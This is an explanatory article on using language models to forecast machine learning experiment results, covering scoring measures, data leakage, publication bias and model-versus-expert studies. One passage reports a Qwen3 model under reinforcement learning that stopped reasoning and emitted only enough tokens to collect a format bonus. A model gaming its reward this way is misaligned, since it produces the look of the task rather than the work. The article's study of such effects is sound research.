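# Language Models Predicting the Outcomes of Machine Learning Experiments Before They Are Run

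## What it means to predict a machine learning experiment

Predicting a machine learning experiment means forecasting its result before anyone runs it. Much of the progress in machine learning comes from trial and error. A researcher changes the program that trains a model, runs it, and checks whether the model's test score has improved. Many changes do nothing or make the score worse, and finding that out takes computer time. Research agents, which are AI systems that propose, code and run experiments in a loop, have made this problem worse because they produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. This has led to interest in outcome predictors, which are models, now often large language models, that read a proposed change and forecast its result.

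### Experiments, interventions and ablations

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a small but complete experiment. It began with a text classifier, a program that sorts passages of text into categories. The classifier counts the words in each passage, gives extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere (a scheme called TF-IDF), and feeds the weighted counts to logistic regression, a simple statistical model that returns a probability for each category. The score was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, averaged over all test passages; lower is better. The classifier scored 0.432, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 65% on the correct category. Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, proposed averaging the classifier's predictions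 with those of a second model, then wrote the code and trained the result. Log loss fell to 0.361, which corresponds to about 70% on the correct category.

An intervention is one defined change, measured against a reference that otherwise stays the same. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. An environment E fixes the reference model, the data, the budget and the benchmark, meaning the test and its scoring rule. Running intervention a in E produces an end state s. The gain g is the difference between the score of s and the score of the reference, with the sign chosen so that a positive number is an improvement. For the text classifier, g = 0.432 − 0.361 = 0.071. The end state depends partly on chance, because two training runs of the same program can start from different random numbers and produce slightly different results. Wang and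 colleagues therefore have their predictor estimate the median gain over possible repeats. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so it is unknown how much of the 0.071 gain a second run would reproduce.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component to see how much it contributed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the name to Allen Newell, who borrowed it from biology in 1975. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell's reason for the method was that even the people who design a system often do not know what each part does. The classic ablation removes a part, but *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well language models plan ablations, also counts changing one. The text classifier's two runs form an ablation when taken in reverse order, because removing the second model from the finished program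 raises log loss from 0.361 to 0.432.

Proposing such a change takes a paragraph of text and a code edit, but running it usually takes much more computing than the text classifier did, where the rules stopped any run after 15 minutes. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected on small language models averaged from 16 H100 hours each (one H100 hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip), for tuning how a finished model serves its users, to about 400, for reinforcement learning on programming problems. An experiment in their mid-range environment took 42.3 H100 hours, or about $127 at $3 an hour. Asking Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to forecast sixteen candidates cost about $6.30 in total, or about 5% of the cost of running one.

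### Which wins, in what order, and by how much

People put the question to a predictor in three forms, and each has its own measures.

The simplest kind of prediction is which of two ideas will work better, for example averaging in a second model or throwing out common words. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of published research ideas and counts the one that does better on more benchmarks as the winner. Accuracy is the share of pairs predicted correctly, and random guessing gets 50% on average. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so a pair with nearly equal results counts as much as a pair with a wide gap. Wide gaps are also easier to predict, so 70% accuracy on one set of pairs may be a better performance than 80% on another.

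When there are more than two candidates, it is natural to ask for a ranking. Spearman's rank correlation compares the predicted order with the actual one. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and actual ranks and n is the number of candidates. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A researcher who can run only a few candidates cares mostly about the top of the list. Regret measures how good those choices are, and equals the gain of the best available candidate minus the gain of the best candidate chosen to run.

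In the third form, the predictor forecasts a number. Bansal and colleagues show their predictors the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the edited lines of code, and ask what the new score will be. Mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and result. R², the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, is the share of variation that the two have in common. It measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall in proportion with the results, so it is unaffected if all the forecasts are too high by the same amount or too small by the same factor. Bansal and colleagues prefer R² to a rank measure because it also reflects how much better one idea is than another.

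These measures can give very different results. Suppose the text classifier has five candidates and two predictors, P and Q. The gain of 0.071 was measured; the other numbers are made up for illustration.

| Candidate | Actual gain | Forecast by P | Forecast by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with a second model | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.010 |
| Count letter sequences as well as words | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
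| Count pairs of neighbouring words | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Drop very rare words | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Drop common words such as "the" | −0.030 | 0.020 | −0.025 |

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Regret when running one candidate | 0 | 0.051 |
| R² | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.050 | 0.014 |

P overrates every change by 0.05 but ranks them all correctly. Q is nearly exact on four candidates but far enough off on the fifth that it ranks the wrong change first. Q's absolute error is less than a third of P's, yet a researcher with money for a single run would gain 0.071 by following P and only 0.020 by following Q. However, P would mislead a researcher deciding whether a change is worth making at all, because it predicts an improvement for all five changes, including the one that does harm.

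A predictor can have a lower average error than another and still rank the candidates less accurately. *LLM Performance Predictors are good initializers for Architecture Search* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, 2023) predicted the quality of translation systems with different architectures (numbers of layers and the like), measured in BLEU, a standard score for translations. The best older predictor was a supernet, one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. OpenAI's GPT-4 missed the true score by 0.29 BLEU on average, and the supernet missed by 0.97. But the supernet ranked the architectures better, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.68. Ties aside, Kendall's correlation is twice the share of pairs ordered correctly, minus one, so the supernet ordered roughly 89% of pairs correctly and GPT-4 84%. The gap in ranking was wider for Mistral 7B, a small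 open model. Its error of 0.75 was also lower than the supernet's, but its Kendall correlation was 0.25, or about 62% of pairs. The supernets underestimated every architecture, which increases the absolute error but can leave their order unchanged.

Models with moderately different errors can also differ widely in how well they order results. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked models to forecast, from a description alone, what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on a benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by about 15 points out of 100 and the open model Qwen3-32B by just under 20, but their pairwise accuracy differed by nearly 20 percentage points. Even a better ranking doesn't guarantee better picks. One of Wang and colleagues' environments is a small language model named Marin. There, records of earlier experiments raised the predictor's Spearman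 correlation from 0.42 to 0.50, but regret also rose very slightly. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the two measures need not move together, because Spearman depends on the whole ranking and regret only on the top of it.

The size of a predictor's errors can matter as well as the order in which it ranks candidates. Jawahar and colleagues cite a case from their earlier work in which a predictor with 38% lower error but a 12% worse Kendall correlation led an automated search to a translation system with 4% higher BLEU.

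### Predictors before language models

Researchers were predicting the results of machine learning experiments before today's language models existed. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used regression trees, which group past cases by their features and average the results in each group. The features included the size of the training data, the vocabulary, the average sentence length and the distance between two languages. Across nine language-processing tasks, the trees predicted results better than simple averages of past results did. For one task, translating talks into English from 54 languages, Xia and colleagues also asked ten translation researchers to make predictions from the same features and past scores. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 7.29 BLEU for the researchers and 6.04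 for the trees, and only one researcher came close to the trees. Without the past scores, the researchers' error was 9.38.

A parallel line of work predicts how well neural network designs will perform. In *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, White, Zela and colleagues (2021) define a performance predictor as any method that estimates the final accuracy or ranking of architectures without fully training them, and they compare 31 of these methods. Some are fitted to hundreds of finished runs and then make each prediction in under a second. Others don't need finished runs but must train each candidate partway and extrapolate its learning curve. A third group computes a statistic from a single small batch of data. Researchers also use statistical models fitted to finished runs to tune hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a training run such as its learning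 rate.

Predictors that learn from finished runs receive each candidate only in a fixed format. An architecture, for example, may be given as a table of which parts connect to which. Xia and colleagues represented the whole model, including its training procedure, as one category label. They named this as a weakness, since a slight change in settings can shift a score without changing the label, and suggested using textual descriptions of models instead. Their tree-based predictors also did poorly on scores unlike those in past results. They predicted the effect of data size well for Turkish (an error of 1.83 BLEU) but poorly for Portuguese (9.97), where the scores were higher than almost any in the past results.

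### What reading text adds

Such a form has no column for "train a second model and average the two", and each new idea of this kind would need its own column. A language model takes as input the proposal as written and the code it changes, and also uses what it has learned from papers and programs about what tends to work.

Researchers moved to text in steps. Jawahar and colleagues still gave GPT-4 a list of settings, along with definitions and ten solved examples. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict numbers directly from code, without hand-made features. It reached the highest average Kendall correlation, 0.46, on five standard collections of architectures where predictors built for graphs had led. Bansal and colleagues' predictors take the entire program and the proposed edit as input.

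Predicting a result from a description of the experiment depends on what the predictor already knows. Park and colleagues also turned each description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and fitted ordinary statistical models to those numbers. On 2025 results, these models were off by about 21 points, compared with 23 for always guessing the average and 14.8 for GPT-5 reading the same descriptions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, isolated the role of this knowledge. They trained models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the early training curves could not reveal its effect. They showed predictors those curves and a description of the change, and asked which of two runs would end better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point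 was right 46% of the time. These forecasts still required running the first fifth of each experiment, and 36 pairs from one set of runs is a narrow base.

### Keeping the answer out of the training data

If a paper reporting the experiment was in the model's training data, a correct answer could come from memory, which doesn't help with an experiment nobody has run. This problem is called data leakage. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), only questions settled before the training cutoff, the date a model's training data ends, are open to leakage.

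In practice, it is hard to be sure which outcomes a model could have seen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish training cutoff dates as guidance and do not guarantee them. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a summit held that November, but gave the summit's date when the prompt stated that its cutoff was November, though this may have been a guess. Only events after the model's release are safely outside its training data. Search tools can also reveal later information, even when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, the engine returned articles on American electoral politics, an association that dates from 2021.

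Researchers have several defences against models recalling or looking up published results. Wen and colleagues tested only on pairs in which at least one idea appeared after their model's cutoff, limited its literature search to earlier papers, and added a set of unpublished ideas. Park and colleagues dropped GPT-5's built-in web search for their main test after an audit showed that the search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. They also found that GPT-5's error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, 14.8 on results from 2025, which came after its cutoff, and 15.0 on 79 results taken from papers as they came out. If GPT-5's accuracy had come mostly from memory, its error should have risen sharply on the later results.

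The surest way to keep a result out of a predictor's training data is to run a new experiment. The 0.361 came from a fresh run, so no model had been trained on it. But the task came from an old contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, and the contest had a public leaderboard. A predictor's training data may well include what worked for earlier contestants, such as averaging models. This is fair knowledge to use, since an experienced researcher would have it too, but it makes the forecast easier than on a problem nobody has tried.

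## Predicting which of two published research ideas works better

Published papers are an easy source of questions for an outcome predictor because they already report experimental results. Wen and colleagues used them to build the first benchmark of pairwise prediction. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety training), and asks which did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Their best system was right on 77% of pairs. This accuracy is hard to judge because the scoring rule is unusual and the system may benefit from researchers' habit of publishing new methods mainly when they win.

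### Turning papers into pairs

Wen and colleagues collected papers from ten conferences in language processing, general machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, extracted the research goal, the competing methods and their scores from each paper. It also summarized each method and was instructed to leave out results. Papers tend to describe their own method at length and competing methods briefly, sometimes in a biased way, so the pipeline summarized each competing method from the paper that introduced it. Wen and colleagues dropped competing methods whose papers they couldn't find.

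The two methods in a pair always come from the same paper's results. Scores from different papers may differ because one team prepared its data differently or trained more parameters, whereas a single team usually keeps such things equal. Wen and colleagues removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. The average pair has only a little over three benchmarks, so a method can be labeled better because it won on two out of three.

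The 6,000 training pairs date from before June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the main model. Each of the 1,585 test pairs has at least one later idea. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers and earned a bonus for catching one another's mistakes. They rechecked 400 pairs in each of four rounds, and the share with a wrong label fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. The most common mistake was to treat a higher score as better when lower was better. Wen and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 abstract gives the same 1,585 pairs and 77%, although the test set they shared with another research group had 1,750 pairs.

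### Searching the literature and learning from outcomes

The system first searches for related research. At least one of the two ideas is new, so no earlier paper compares them directly, and the model looks for papers on similar ideas or on their components. Each query returns 15 papers. The model summarizes each one for the query, discards the irrelevant ones, and decides whether to search again. Reading full papers made a large difference. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any search, 38.8% with only abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. Abstracts leave out most ablations and detailed comparisons, and Wen and colleagues found that using them pushed the model towards older ideas.

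The second part is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Wen and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the goal, the two ideas and the search results for each training pair, and trained it to output only the winner. Accuracy on the full test set rose from about 51% to 77.0%. They also tried to teach the model to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 wrote several separate chains of reasoning for each training pair, and they trained it on ones that reached the correct answer. This version scored only 48%. They suspect the reasoning was poor to begin with, and a model that does little better than guessing will often reach the right answer for bad reasons.

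The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field.

### Right in both orders

Language models that compare two texts often favour one position, such as the first. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues asked the model every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times.

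Because a model must pick the better idea in both orders, guessing with a separate coin flip for each order has an expected score of 25% (½ × ½). A model that always picks the first idea listed scores zero. Random guessing gives the usual 50% only if the guesser picks the same idea in both orders, for example by flipping one coin per pair.

A score under this rule can be converted into ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy averaged over the two orders. Let a be the share of pairs the model gets right in both orders, and c the share on which it gives the same answer in both. When the answer changes with the order, the model is right in exactly one of the two orders, so ordinary accuracy is a + (1 − c)/2.

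Untuned GPT-4.1 with search picked the better idea in both orders on 51.4% of pairs, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often its answer changed with the order. If its answer never changed, its ordinary accuracy was also 51.4%, which is close to chance. If its answer changed on 15% of pairs, ordinary accuracy was 58.9%. The highest possible figure is 75.7%, which would require the model to be right on every pair where its answer stayed the same. The claim that untuned models "perform no better than random guessing" therefore holds only if their answers almost never depended on the order. Fine-tuning improved accuracy regardless, because the tuned model's ordinary accuracy was at least 77%, above the untuned model's highest possible figure.

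Scores well below 50% are also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1's score of 38.8% with abstracts could come from unstable answers, a steady preference for older ideas that mostly lost, or both.

### A second set of pairs, from public leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same scoring rule but also reports how often each model's answers were stable. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that collected published results into leaderboards, each ranking methods by their scores on one benchmark. The two ideas in a pair usually come from different papers, and the model predicts which did better on a particular benchmark. Naming the benchmark makes the prediction more specific, but results from different papers lack the matched conditions of a comparison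 within one paper.

Mule and colleagues also left out pairs of ideas with similar scores. They measured each gap in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores and kept only pairs about one, two or three standard deviations apart, which excluded any pair closer than 0.8. A researcher choosing between two similar candidates would often face a pair that close. No idea appears in both the 10,619 training pairs and the 869 test pairs, but the two sets cover the same years and many of the same leaderboards, so a model can learn in training what kind of method does well on a given benchmark.

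Mule and colleagues trained two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest method was again fine-tuning on outcomes alone, which brought Qwen3 to 77.1% accuracy and Llama to 56.5%. They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 to explain its predictions. The model first learned from a small set of explanations from papers of why one method beat another. It then wrote four attempts at each question and received 3 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and small bonuses for the right format. Training made the better-scoring attempts more likely, and the model reached 71.4%. When the researchers skipped the initial training on explanations, the model eventually stopped reasoning and wrote only nine tokens (words or pieces of words), just enough to get the format bonus and give its answer.

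The last column of this table applies the formula above to their results, on the assumption that the models always gave an answer.

| Model | Same answer in both orders | Right in both orders | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 29% | 20.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 59% | 40.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5, untuned, high reasoning effort | 89% | 61.1% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 88% | 71.4% | 77% |
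| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on outcomes | 94% | 77.1% | 80% |

Untuned Qwen3's ordinary accuracy is slightly better than chance, but it appears worse than chance under the strict rule because its answer usually depends on which idea comes first. Fine-tuning on outcomes raised its strict score by 57 points and its ordinary accuracy by 24, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to ignore the order. GPT-5 was well above chance without tuning, but it may have remembered some of the results, since many were public before its training cutoff. Showing it three solved examples did not help.

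The fine-tuned Qwen3 was more accurate when the gap between the two ideas was wider. It got 70.9% of pairs right at one standard deviation and about 85% at two or three. But GPT-5 got 61.9% of the closest pairs right and 56.0% of the widest, though only 91 pairs were in the widest group.

The small models lost most of their advantage on another test, which Mule and colleagues built from 705 pairs on leaderboards outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later and no minimum gap. The best Qwen3 version chose correctly in both orders for 49.1% of pairs, and GPT-5 did so for 46.0%. The Qwen3 model gave the same answer in both orders for about 80% of pairs, which puts its accuracy in a single order at roughly 59%. They also had the models rank all the ideas on a leaderboard by how many comparisons each one won. On the original language-processing leaderboards, the same Qwen3 model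 put the true winner first 50% of the time and GPT-5 35%. On the leaderboards outside language processing, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, with 43% against 41%.

### Picking the authors' own idea

The main objection to training and testing on papers is publication bias. Researchers often don't publish a new method that performs worse than existing ones, so in published papers the new method usually wins. A predictor could therefore score well just by recognizing which method the paper introduces. That would be useless to a researcher choosing among their own ideas, because all of them are new.

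The bias can be very strong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. Of these, 93% reported beating standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines. The paper also cites psychology research in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44% did when the journal had promised to publish whatever the outcome. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) finds that proposed methods for choosing a model's input variables also almost always win, and that they generally win more often when tested on fewer datasets and against fewer rivals.

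Even a correct label can mislead if the winning idea was compared with a weak baseline. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built simple alternatives to the deep learning methods in 36 published studies, and these matched or beat the published methods on 12 of the 36 tasks. A predictor trained on such papers learns to predict the reported results, which may differ from those of a fairer comparison.

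Wen and colleagues don't report how often a paper's own method won in their test pairs. This is the most important missing number, because if that method won 80% of the time, always picking it would beat their system. They did take several steps that bear on the objection, some more directly than others.

Summarizing each rival idea from its own paper removes the contrast between a long, favourable description and a short, dismissive one. But the content can still reveal which idea is newer, for example when one method is designed to fix a weakness in the other. GPT-4.1 may also recognize the older idea. Every test pair includes an idea from after its cutoff, so an unfamiliar idea is likely to be the new one. Wen and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 Turbo's small gain shows that the data had no trivial shortcuts. The small gain doesn't rule out recognition as a shortcut, because many of the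 rival ideas would have been unfamiliar to GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

Their test for recency comes closest to addressing the objection. They divided the test pairs by whether the newer idea won, the older idea won, or the two appeared within three months of each other, and found about the same accuracy in each group. A system that always picked the newer idea would have failed on every pair that the older one won, so that rule alone can't explain the 77% accuracy. However, a pair can also consist of two rival methods that a paper compared with its own, so some of the pairs that the older idea won may not include the paper's own method. Wen and colleagues don't separate these pairs from the rest.

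Two other tests were less relevant to publication bias. The system slightly preferred longer descriptions, but could still often recognize a long, complicated idea that didn't work. Adding the names of famous laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the losing ideas did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. This shows that the system isn't easily swayed by prestige, but not whether it can recognize the authors' own method.

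Wen and colleagues then used a language model to look for shortcuts that they hadn't thought of. The model compared ideas that the system preferred with those it rejected, five pairs at a time, and suggested 500 features that might distinguish them, such as the use of more advanced mathematics. For each feature, the model checked in which test pairs the winner fitted it better than the loser did. After filtering, 289 features remained. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winner fitted the feature better and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. Wen and colleagues flagged 34 features as possible problems because accuracy in the second group fell below 62%.

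So the system does not depend heavily on most of these features. The exceptions include being more complex, being more specialized for the task, and offering a new conceptual framework, all of which one might expect of a paper's own method. For the conceptual framework feature, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 61.2%. The filtering also discarded any feature that fitted more than 75% of the winners, so if papers' own methods won more often than that, "is the newly proposed method" would have been removed before it was tested.

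A more direct control is to collect pairs on which the suspected shortcut always fails. *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains models to judge research ideas, includes a set of pairs in which a weak human idea always loses to one written by a language model. Always preferring the human idea would score 0% on this set, while the paper's two trained models score 71.6% and 76.7%. The set can't rule out the opposite bias, since always preferring the language model's idea would score 100%. Its labels also come from people's judgement rather than from experiments. The equivalent for Wen and colleagues would be a set of pairs in which a paper's own method lost.

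The leaderboard pairs avoid part of the problem because no single team chose both the new method and its opponents. But newer methods still usually win. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won 55% of pairs, the older won 21%, and the rest were from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing when the years were equal, would score about 67%, as good as GPT-5's ordinary accuracy. Mule and colleagues defend the use of recency because later methods do tend to be better. Using recency is fair when predicting an old leaderboard, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two ideas from the same week.

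The Qwen3 model fine-tuned on outcomes scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had. On the 202 pairs from the same year, it scored 65.4%, against 50% for a consistent guess. This suggests that the model can judge the ideas themselves to some extent, though less well than its overall score of 77.1% implies.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on the 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues. The best, one of the versions trained to explain itself, scored 67.5%. In most of its training pairs, the two ideas came from different papers, so it had little chance to learn to recognize which of two ideas in a paper was the authors' own. It could still have learned that newer ideas tend to win, which would often favor the same idea. The model sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea more recent, even though the descriptions contained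 no dates. But it was nearly as accurate on leaderboard pairs that the older idea won (73.0%) as on those that the newer one won (76.1%), so its stated reason may not be what determined its choices.

Neither dataset contains ideas that researchers tried and abandoned without publishing. A predictor trained only on published ideas gets few examples of outright failures, which a research agent would need it to screen out.

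### Ideas that nobody had published

One way to avoid publication bias is to run a set of ideas and keep every result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written either by a human expert or by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, and their pay did not depend on whether the idea worked.

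Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 ideas from this project. They paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method that the researcher had compared it with. After they removed ties, 33 pairs were left, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Flipping a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the system's true accuracy on such ideas could be no better than chance or as high as on published pairs.

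A coin flip may also be too easy a comparison. Every pair sets a new idea against a baseline, so a predictor could always pick the new idea or always pick the baseline. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report how many of the new ideas won. If 21 or more of the 33 results went the same way, one of these two strategies would have done at least as well as the system. The chance of that is about one in six even if the new idea and the baseline were equally likely to win each comparison.

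The missing count also matters for publication bias, because a system that had merely learned to favour new methods would have done well if most of the new ideas won. If most of them lost, that preference would have lowered its score, and 21 correct answers would be good evidence of real judgement. Reviewers' scores suggest that many of the ideas were disappointing, especially the machine-written ones. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI agent's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 on average, and afterwards other reviewers rated their actual effectiveness at 4.1. The human ideas averaged 4.8 both times. But these scores are opinions about how well each idea worked, and they can't be converted into a count of wins.

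A larger test would help. If the system's true accuracy is 64%, the test would need about 80 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a consistent coin flip at the usual 5% level (one-sided). At 103 hours per idea, that would take researchers more than 8,000 hours.

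## How models compare with expert researchers

Few studies have tested models and expert researchers on the same task. In one, a model did slightly better than natural language processing researchers at predicting which of two published ideas had worked, but the sample was small. In a later, more thorough study, models and experts each chose a series of experiments, and the best model needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same results. Models do worse than people on benchmarks that measure agreement with researchers' preferences, which is a different skill from predicting results.

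### Forty-five pairs of published ideas

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers to compete with their fine-tuned model, five for each of five topics such as reasoning and agents. The researchers had written 19 papers each on average, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Each topic had 6 to 12 pairs of ideas from the test set, 45 in all, and its five experts judged all of its pairs. For each pair, the experts chose the idea they thought had performed better and wrote down a reason, which took 9.1 minutes on average. Three of the 225 answers didn't count because the expert had already read about both ideas.

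| Predictor | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin flip. The model got seven more pairs right, but how convincing that lead is depends on how often the model and the majority disagreed, which Wen and colleagues don't report. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the model was right on every pair that the majority got right, and about 20% of the time if their successes were unrelated.

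The model beat the best experts by only two pairs. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic by their score on these same pairs, which inflates the 60%. The inflation is large because each person judged so few pairs. If five people each flipped coins for nine pairs, the top scorer would get 69% right on average. The experts' answers overlapped somewhat, which lowers the expected top score, but 60% is still no evidence that any of them could do the task.

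The experts didn't agree much either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so if five people answered by flipping coins, each would still match the group's majority 69% of the time.

The model had an advantage over the experts because it had trained on earlier pairs and could learn what usually wins in published comparisons, practice the experts didn't have. But it was also scored more strictly, since it had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, while the experts answered only once. The pairs also seem to have been hard, because the model got fewer right than the roughly 35 expected from its overall accuracy of 77%. Wen and colleagues report that the experts were often misled by mathematically complex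 ideas that didn't work.

A researcher deciding what to run next on their own project knows the code, the data, and which recent experiments failed. By contrast, nine minutes with someone else's idea tests general knowledge of a field and leaves little time to read even one related paper. Past results help people predict, as they did for the translation researchers in the study by Xia and colleagues. So a researcher who lost to the model on these 45 pairs might still beat it on their own project.

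Models have a much clearer lead in neuroscience, but on an easier task. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a benchmark called BrainBench from recent journal abstracts. For each question, models and experts see the real abstract and a copy with a changed result, and pick the real one. In an example from *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, "decreases" is changed to "increases". The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4%.

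Both versions of the abstract share text that the authors wrote knowing how the study came out. Their choice of background and emphasis can hint at the real result, which makes the task easier. A proposal for an experiment that nobody has run contains no such hints. Luo and colleagues found that models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so the models were using the surrounding text. The description of the methods in that text may have helped as much as any hints. Wen and colleagues note that even a small fine-tuned model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, scores above 80% on the task.

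### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

A fairer test would give experts time to get to know a problem and let them learn from their own results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, did this. It measured experimental taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, separately from the skill of coding them. Prediction is part of experimental taste because a good forecast can make an experiment unnecessary.

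The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no solutions end up in training data, but they published an unused one. This task supplies about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Chinese down to 12 million in Zulu. The goal is to choose 500 million tokens that will train the best small language model, with all nine languages counting equally. The model's design and training program are fixed, apart from settings such as the learning rate.

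The study splits the work between two roles to separate taste from coding. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes each experiment in words. In the sample task, a first experiment might give every language an equal share of the tokens, with no filtering. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them. Other language models check the messages in both directions. They reject descriptions that are too vague to carry out or that dictate the code, and reports that contain research advice. The Researcher sees the validation score, but the final result is based on a hidden test score.

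Each attempt ends after 40 H100 hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each of 20 models six attempts at each task. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and the median expert then worked for 67 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

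The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task. As in the study of published ideas, the experimenters picked the best expert after seeing the results, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's score, while the models' scores are averages over all their attempts.

### How much computing good choices save

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less computing a Researcher needs than the expert baseline to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever attempt did worse:

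compute multiplier = expert's H100 hours ÷ model's H100 hours, both at that score

Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours, and the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model ends below the expert, at a score the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The average over attempts and tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average to 1. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, but not that half as many chips would be enough to finish in the same time, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

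The method always counts all 40 hours of the weaker attempt, even if that attempt stopped improving earlier. In the first example, the expert might have reached their final score after 25 hours and made no progress in the last 15. The multiplier would still be 2, although the expert took only 1.25 times as long as the model to reach that score. Counting those 15 hours is defensible because the expert was trying to improve and failed, but this makes the gap between two similar attempts look larger.

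Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how long each attempt took to reach them. The multiplier is 0 at the score of a deliberately simple solution and 1 at the best expert's final score.

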